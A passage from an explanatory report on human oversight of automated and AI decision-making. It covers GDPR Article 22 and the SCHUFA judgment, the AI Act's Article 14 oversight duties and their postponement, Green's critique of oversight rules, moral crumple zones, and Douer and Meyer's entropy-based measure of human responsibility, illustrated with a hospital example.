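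Losing a skill is therefore safest when people can still notice mistakes without it, in time to correct them. If the hospital's software fails to book transport, the patient will be left waiting at the door, so nobody needs to remember how to plan the routes by hand. A missed adenoma, however, may stay hidden for years. Buijsman and colleagues similarly explain that the calculator is far more reliable than AI and that its serious failures are easier to spot.

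Beginners may need to practise a skill even if they will later hand it over to a machine. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz for developers, partly because remembering exact commands will matter less as AI writes more code. Yet the developers who had to write the code themselves were better at debugging, a skill they would need to supervise an AI system. Buijsman and colleagues argue that children should learn arithmetic before they rely on calculators, because it gives them a feeling for numbers.

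For skills that people must keep, van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. Instructions alone may not secure that practice. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Switching the software off would prevent this, but the Polish clinics did so for almost half of their examinations and the detection rate still fell. If the software was to blame, time without it did not protect the doctors' performance. The doctors may also have needed feedback on what they had missed, perhaps from a colleague who reviewed some of their recordings.

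## Laws that require a human decision, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, European law has required people to take part in certain decisions that software could make alone. Lawmakers expect these people to catch mistakes and listen to those affected. That takes skill, attention and time, which people who work alongside reliable machines may no longer have. If a person approves a machine's mistake, someone must also decide how much that person is to blame.

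### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, governs how organisations use information about people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is software refusing an online credit application without human involvement.

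Under three exceptions, an organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their side and demand that a human intervene. The rules are stricter for sensitive information, including health data. A hospital that wanted software alone to decide which patients to accept for home care would need safeguards and either each patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

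Because of the word "solely", it might seem easy to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A related question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the companies buying its scores made the decisions.

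The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected this defence. The case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court examined three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be solely automated, and it must significantly affect the person. The Court held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that the score was solely automated. On the third condition, the German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Since the score played "a determining role", the Court held that producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

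If SCHUFA's score had not counted as a decision, the woman could have been left without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring, and the bank generally could not explain a score it had only bought. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. Scoring like SCHUFA's is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The German court doubted that German law provided one, because it covered the use of scores but not their production.

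The judgment matters for decision support because the Court looked at how banks used the score, not only at who made the final decision. But the Court didn't say how often a bank must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, since an employee who carefully checks every file may still usually agree with an accurate score.

The judgment doesn't automatically apply to the hospital, where one organisation might both produce the scores and act on them. The 60 patients who never appear on the nurse's screen probably have the strongest case, because no person considers them. They would still have to show that not getting extra help affected them significantly.

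The UK, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, now addresses token human approval more directly. Under the amended text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, anyone judging whether human involvement in a decision was "meaningful" must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The EU may also change its rules. In August 2026, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

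### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education and credit scoring, and some in regulated products such as medical devices. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with oversight measures that suit each system's risks, autonomy and setting. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things an overseer must be able to do.

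| What the overseer must be able to do | At the hospital |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The nurse knows that the model's training data included few cancer patients |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may be inclined to accept a score without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 0.20 means about one in five such patients will return |
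| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can arrange a home visit for a patient with a low score |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt automatic bookings without losing the visits already arranged |

Article 14 requires people to approve individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That requirement may not apply to policing, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. For most other high-risk systems, Article 14 could allow the kind of supervision that Anthropic recommends for its agents, in which a person monitors the work and steps in when necessary.

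The AI Act mentions automation bias, but only as something overseers should remain aware of. Awareness may not help much, since the students in the 1999 flight experiment followed wrong advice even though they knew the aid was imperfect. It is also harder for an inspector to check whether a nurse still remembers a warning after 50 routine approvals than to check whether the supplier's manual contains it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, raises this enforcement problem and argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. A supplier can put a warning on the nurse's screen, but the hospital decides how much time she has for each patient.

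Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. None of these provisions requires overseers to catch a minimum number of errors. A hospital could train its nurses and give them an override button without knowing whether they would use it when needed.

### When the duties apply

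The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before the first were due to start on 2 August 2026. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance. It did not change the wording of Article 14.

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
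|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are part of products covered by EU safety law, such as certain medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

If a high-risk system is already in use when the duties start, they apply to it only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company could therefore install a system in 2027 and use it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This gives companies a reason to install systems early and keep old designs, even when a new design would be easier to oversee.

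The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. The change doesn't remove the separate requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and identifies two flaws. One is that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight the policies require.

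The second flaw is that if people can't reliably correct an algorithm, requiring them to do so makes a faulty system look acceptable without making it safer. Suppose a court wants to buy software that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, and critics object that it is inaccurate. Officials can reply that a judge will always make the final decision, which shifts the argument to the judge's role but doesn't make the software more accurate. If the software later contributes to an unjust sentence, its supplier can say that the software only gave advice, and the officials can blame the judge.

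The experiments on advice and approval largely support Green's first point, but they don't show that overseers are useless. The testers who reviewed coding requests refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but even that would help if nothing else could stop those commands. Results also vary with the task and the person's ability. Green's second point depends more on politics. Officials might have bought the same software without any oversight rule, in which case the rule did not make the purchase possible.

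A better reply to Green is that the law gives people other jobs besides watching for errors. Article 22 also lets a person contest a decision. A nurse who reviews a patient's complaint, unlike one who watches hundreds of routine bookings, knows that something may be wrong and can spend time on one case. She also hears facts that may not be in the records, such as that the daughter who was going to look after her father has moved away. The weaknesses that make people poor monitors matter much less here. A right to human review can also be valuable because it gives people a hearing, even when the decision stays the same.

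This reply justifies human review after a complaint, but it doesn't justify relying on people to catch errors before they do harm. Many patients will never learn that a model gave them a low score, and some will be too ill to complain, so a hospital also needs a way to find mistakes that nobody reports.

Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to use the algorithm. For example, if experiments showed that judges could not recognise the software's mistakes, the agency could no longer cite the judges' involvement as a reason to buy it.

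The advantage of this approach is that the agency has to show, before anyone is harmed, that oversight works. A public hospital, for example, would have to publish its trials of a model that predicts readmissions, including how many planted errors its nurses found.

But a test before adoption shows only how people perform when a system is new. After a year without problems, they may check less carefully or lose some of the skill they had during the test. Unless the hospital is required to repeat the test, a good early result could give the same false reassurance that Green criticises. Testing also costs money, which could keep a small agency from adopting a useful system. Green's proposal covers governments, so a private company such as SCHUFA would need a different body to review its evidence.

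### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person with limited control over an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She adapts the term from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice temporarily blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, misunderstood what was happening and lost control. They made serious mistakes, but blaming only them would ignore that automation had left them with little practice for this situation and then returned control at a very difficult moment, much as Bainbridge had warned in 1983.

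Oversight laws could create more people in this position. If a hospital names a nurse as the overseer of 200 automated decisions a day, her name will be in the record when one of them harms a patient. Investigators can find her approval more easily than the earlier decision to give her only two minutes per case. A court can also hold the hospital or the supplier liable. Elish warns about where blame tends to go, but a few case studies can't show how often this happens.

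### Measuring a person's contribution

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties for which a person is accountable, from causal responsibility, how much she contributes to the outcome. Someone in a moral crumple zone has a great deal of role responsibility but little causal responsibility.

Their measure of causal responsibility asks how well an observer could predict a person's choice from the system's output alone. If the output always reveals what she will do, her contribution is zero. If it gives no clue to her choice, her contribution is 100%. The formula is:

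$$\text{Resp}(X) = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

Here *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the system's output. *H*(*X*) is the entropy of her choice, a measure of how uncertain it is before anyone sees the output:

$$H(X) = -\sum_{x} p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

*p*(*x*) is the probability of choice *x*. With two options, entropy is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the system's output. The measure is therefore the share of the original uncertainty that the output does not remove.

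Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students in a simulated factory inspection. Each product appeared as a rectangle on a screen. Defective products tended to be longer than good ones, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could be certain. A red or green light showed how a system had classified the product, and the student then accepted or rejected it. The rectangles were harder to tell apart for half the students. Everyone worked with two systems, one right 87% of the time and the other 69%.

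The researchers compared three values for responsibility. Theoretical responsibility is what the formula gives for someone who uses the system as well as possible. Measured responsibility comes from the choices the students made. Felt responsibility comes from their answers to a questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | System | Theoretical | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
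| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

All three values fell when the system was better and rose when the student was better. The gap was biggest when students with the hard task used the accurate system. They should have nearly always followed the light, but they overestimated their own ability and contributed so much that they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and obeying the light every time. A law that aimed simply to maximise the human contribution could therefore do harm.

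In a second experiment, 30 students did the hard task with two systems that were equally good at telling products apart. The first gave each kind of mistake the same weight as the students' scoring rules did. The second gave so much weight to missed defects that it showed red for about 80% of products, only half of which were defective. Measured responsibility was 43% with the first system and 85% with the second. A hospital would face the same problem if it bought a model whose supplier had set a very low threshold for flagging patients. However good the model was, the nurse would have to work out for herself which of the many flagged patients needed help.

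Across the six combinations in the two experiments, the correlation between theoretical and average measured responsibility was 0.98, so the values rose and fell together, but they could still differ widely, as 12% and 46% do. Felt responsibility also followed measured responsibility closely, but it depended most on how good the students thought the system was, so people with a wrong impression of the machine might misjudge their own part. The participants were students doing a simple task, and they learned immediately whether they were right, which clinicians seldom do.

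### A clinician who nearly always agrees

Suppose a clinician decides whether each of 1,000 patients is ready to go home. A model that is right 95% of the time recommends discharge for half of them. She departs from its advice in 20 cases, ten in each direction. Her choices are evenly divided, so *H*(*X*) is 1, and her responsibility is:

$$-(0.98 \log_2 0.98 + 0.02 \log_2 0.02) \approx 0.14$$

Her contribution is 14%, although she departed from the model's advice in only 2% of cases. The measure depends on how predictable her choices are from the advice, not on how many decisions she changed. It would be zero if she always followed the advice or always did the opposite, because an observer could then predict every choice.

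The 14% doesn't show whether she helped. If all 20 of her departures from the model corrected mistakes, she would be right about 970 patients, compared with the model's 950. If she departed at random, she would correct about one mistake and introduce 19, so she would be right about 932 patients. The measure would be the same in both cases.

Her score also doesn't measure whether she was thinking for herself, because the formula uses only how often her choices match the model's. She would still score 14% if she had made every decision before seeing the advice, since an accurate clinician and an accurate model will usually agree. To find out how much the model influences her, the hospital could ask her to record her own decision first in a sample of cases, then count how often she changes it after seeing the model's.

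Douer and Meyer warn that organisations may include people in automated decisions just to satisfy rules such as Article 22, even if those people contribute very little. A low score is a good reason to investigate whether this has happened at the hospital. But the score is an average over many decisions, and Douer and Meyer say it does not measure responsibility for a single past event.

If a patient dies after a clinician follows a model's wrong recommendation, an investigator would have to find out what she could have known and done that day to judge her share of the blame. Assigning her a figure such as 14% would not settle the question. If the patient told her that he could not breathe and she discharged him on the model's recommendation, she bears much of the blame, however rarely she overrules the model. Most of the blame belongs to the people who designed her job if the hospital gave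 her thirty seconds and no access to his records.
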